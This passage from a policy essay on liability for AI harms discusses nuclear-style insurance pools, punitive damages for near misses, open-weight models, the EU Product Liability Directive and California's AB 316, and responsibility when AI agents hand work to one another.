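The comparison with nuclear insurers is less encouraging in other respects. A reactor inspector examines a machine that changes slowly and follows known physics, whereas an AI developer may release several models in a year, and its own researchers often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does. An insurer that cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one will charge both the same, as in the last row of the table of precautions. It is also hard to know how much insurers contributed to the nuclear industry's record, since a government regulator was inspecting the same plants.

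It is also unclear where the money would come from. Trout thinks that raising the limit much above about $200 billion, some twelve times the total available under the American nuclear scheme, would make developers reduce their activity rather than take more care. Members of the Paris Convention agreed in 2004 to raise operators' minimum liability to €700 million, but the change took effect only in 2022. Faure and Vanden Borre reported in 2008 that it had been delayed partly because operators could not find insurance for that amount. An AI pool would presumably begin with much less than $200 billion, leaving the public to cover the rest.

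Two later papers take up the nuclear comparison. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) defends it against critics who say AI has little in common with nuclear weapons, arguing that the right comparison is with civilian power stations. It concedes that the sources and likelihood of a catastrophe can seem much less clear for AI than for nuclear power. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident". Doubts over whether California's SB 53 covered the Hugging Face breach support this prediction, and companies would argue much harder with billions of dollars at stake. A reactor accident is easier to recognise because instruments can measure the radiation.

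### Charging for near misses

Even a generous insurance scheme cannot cover a disaster too large for anyone to pay for, or one that leaves nobody to sue. To get around this, the American legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The punitive damages would reflect the catastrophe that did not happen.

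To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million. No court could collect $1 trillion from the developer. But suppose the same flaw also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an accident that does $10 million of damage. If courts charge the developer an extra $10 billion for each such accident, its expected extra payment is also $100 million (1 per cent of $10 billion). The developer then has as much reason to fix the flaw as if it could pay for the catastrophe.

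The idea is ingenious because it gives developers a reason to fear the worst outcome before it happens. But it works only if small accidents and catastrophe have a common cause. Otherwise, a developer could fix only the flaws behind small accidents and escape the charge while leaving the larger danger in place. It also requires judges and juries to estimate how close a system came to catastrophe. If the true chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100,000, the right charge would be $1 billion, and no court could confidently tell these two cases apart.

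Two rules of American law are also obstacles. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them without it. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional, and in the example they are a thousand times the compensation. Legislators could change the first rule, but probably not the second. They might avoid it by imposing a regulatory penalty instead of damages, though the government would then have to make the same estimate.

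Weil and Trout disagree about whether to limit developers' liability. Trout wants a limit so that developers can buy affordable insurance, and would have the government cover the uninsurable remainder. Weil wants developers to bear the cost of that remainder. Trout's approach is easier to put into practice, but it leaves the largest risks with taxpayers, who do not decide how a model is trained. If governments accept that role, they should at least charge each developer according to the risk it poses. The second layer of the American nuclear scheme does not do this.

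### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the hardest case for any plan that makes the developer pay for all harm, because the developer cannot monitor how people use their copies or withdraw them. An insurer could inspect the model before release, but not the thousands of versions others make from it.

If the developer had to pay for every catastrophe that any copy of its model caused, few companies would publish their weights, and researchers and small firms would lose a cheap source of models that they can examine and adapt. But if publishing the weights ended the developer's liability, companies could publish them to escape it. A university group or a company abroad might not have the money to pay damages, or might ignore an American judgment.

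A sensible middle course would hold the developer liable for dangers it could have found before release, including the likelihood that people would remove the safeguards. The developer could not have prevented every harm, but it chose to release a model that it could not recall. People who later changed the model would be liable for their changes, if they could be identified.

Deliberate misuse of a closed model raises a similar question, as when a criminal tricks a model into helping with an attack on a water supply. Nuclear law makes operators pay even for damage caused by terrorism, partly because an operator can guard its site. A developer can also guard its model, by checking who its customers are and refusing dangerous requests, so there is a fair argument for making it pay the victims. But a business that ignores the developer's warnings, or switches off a safeguard to save money,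 should not escape liability just because the law assigns it to the developer. An exception that let the developer recover the compensation from such a business would give both some incentive to prevent misuse.

Developers could also avoid liability by putting their riskiest models in subsidiaries with few assets. After an accident at a Japanese nuclear fuel plant in 1999, insurance covered only ¥1 billion, and the parent company, Sumitomo, paid the remaining ¥13.5 billion. A developer might not do the same for its subsidiary. Compulsory insurance would deal with this problem better than a claim against the subsidiary.

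### Europe makes several companies liable for the whole

The EU has chosen a different approach for ordinary harms. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024 and due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them. That company must then recover the others' shares itself.

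Suppose a court awards €500,000 to the patient whom the prescribing agent poisoned. She could claim it from the small company that sold the agent, and also from the model's developer or the connector firm if its part was defective and contributed to the harm. If the small company went bankrupt, she could collect the full amount from either of the other two, provided that firm was liable. The connector firm, which the AI Act barely regulates, could therefore end up paying the most. The developer would have a decent defence, because the maker of a component is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product, and the small company had designed its agent to ignore the date.

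The Directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose the evidence it holds, and can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. The patient would still have to show that a defect was likely, but she would not have to reconstruct the whole chain from outside.

Joint and several liability protects victims better than it encourages care. Suppose the five firms with the $1 billion risk were liable in this way, and a court later divided the bill equally among those that could pay. If all five were solvent, each would again expect to pay a fifth and would not spend $3 million on the precaution. If four were likely to go bankrupt, the fifth would face the whole loss and would have a strong reason to take the precaution, provided it was able to. Dividing the bill by fault would work better, but the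 court would again have to find out who did what.

Many harms fall outside the Directive. Only individuals can claim, and they can claim for death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data, but not for purely financial loss. As a company, Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI. The Directive also does not usually make the hospital that used the agent liable, because the hospital did not make the product. The patient would have to sue the hospital under national law and normally prove that it was at fault.

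The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with claims of that second kind. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume, in some cases, that a company's breach of its duties had led to the AI's harmful output. Member states and the Parliament could not agree on the proposal, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw it. The Commission had a reasonable argument that the new product rules already covered much of what the directive would have. But those rules mostly concern makers, so a patient will find it easier to sue the company that built an AI system than the hospital that used it badly.

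### "The AI did it"

California has dealt with only one part of the problem. Under its law AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI caused it autonomously. The law rejects what Nissenbaum called blaming the computer. It also rules out, as a legal defence, the argument that Matthias based on the example of a lift whose behaviour nobody could predict.

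But AB 316 does not make anyone liable. A plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case, and a defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or shares the fault with others. In the medicine case, none of the five organisations could blame the model for acting by itself, but each could still blame the other four.

The gap grows when AI agents pass work to other agents. In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan describes a system in which one company's agent receives a request, divides it into tasks and passes them to agents that other companies built. No person chooses that combination. If the harm comes from the way the agents worked together, a court may struggle to decide who assembled the product, and the victim may have no record of what one agent passed to the next. AB 316 stops every company from blaming the AI, but does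 not determine which company should pay.

Srinivasan would require a log of each time one agent hands work to another, and a reliable way to trace each agent to its developer. These measures would help under almost any liability rule, because a company that had paid the victim could show what the other companies had done. They would also make a negligence rule more practical by letting courts see more of each firm's conduct.

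Srinivasan also suggests that legislators could presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise. Victims could then pursue one company first without excusing the rest, and that company would at least have built the agent that chose the other companies' agents. But if the developer is a start-up with very little money, the presumption would do victims little good unless the law also required it to carry insurance and an insurer was willing to cover an agent that picks its own partners.
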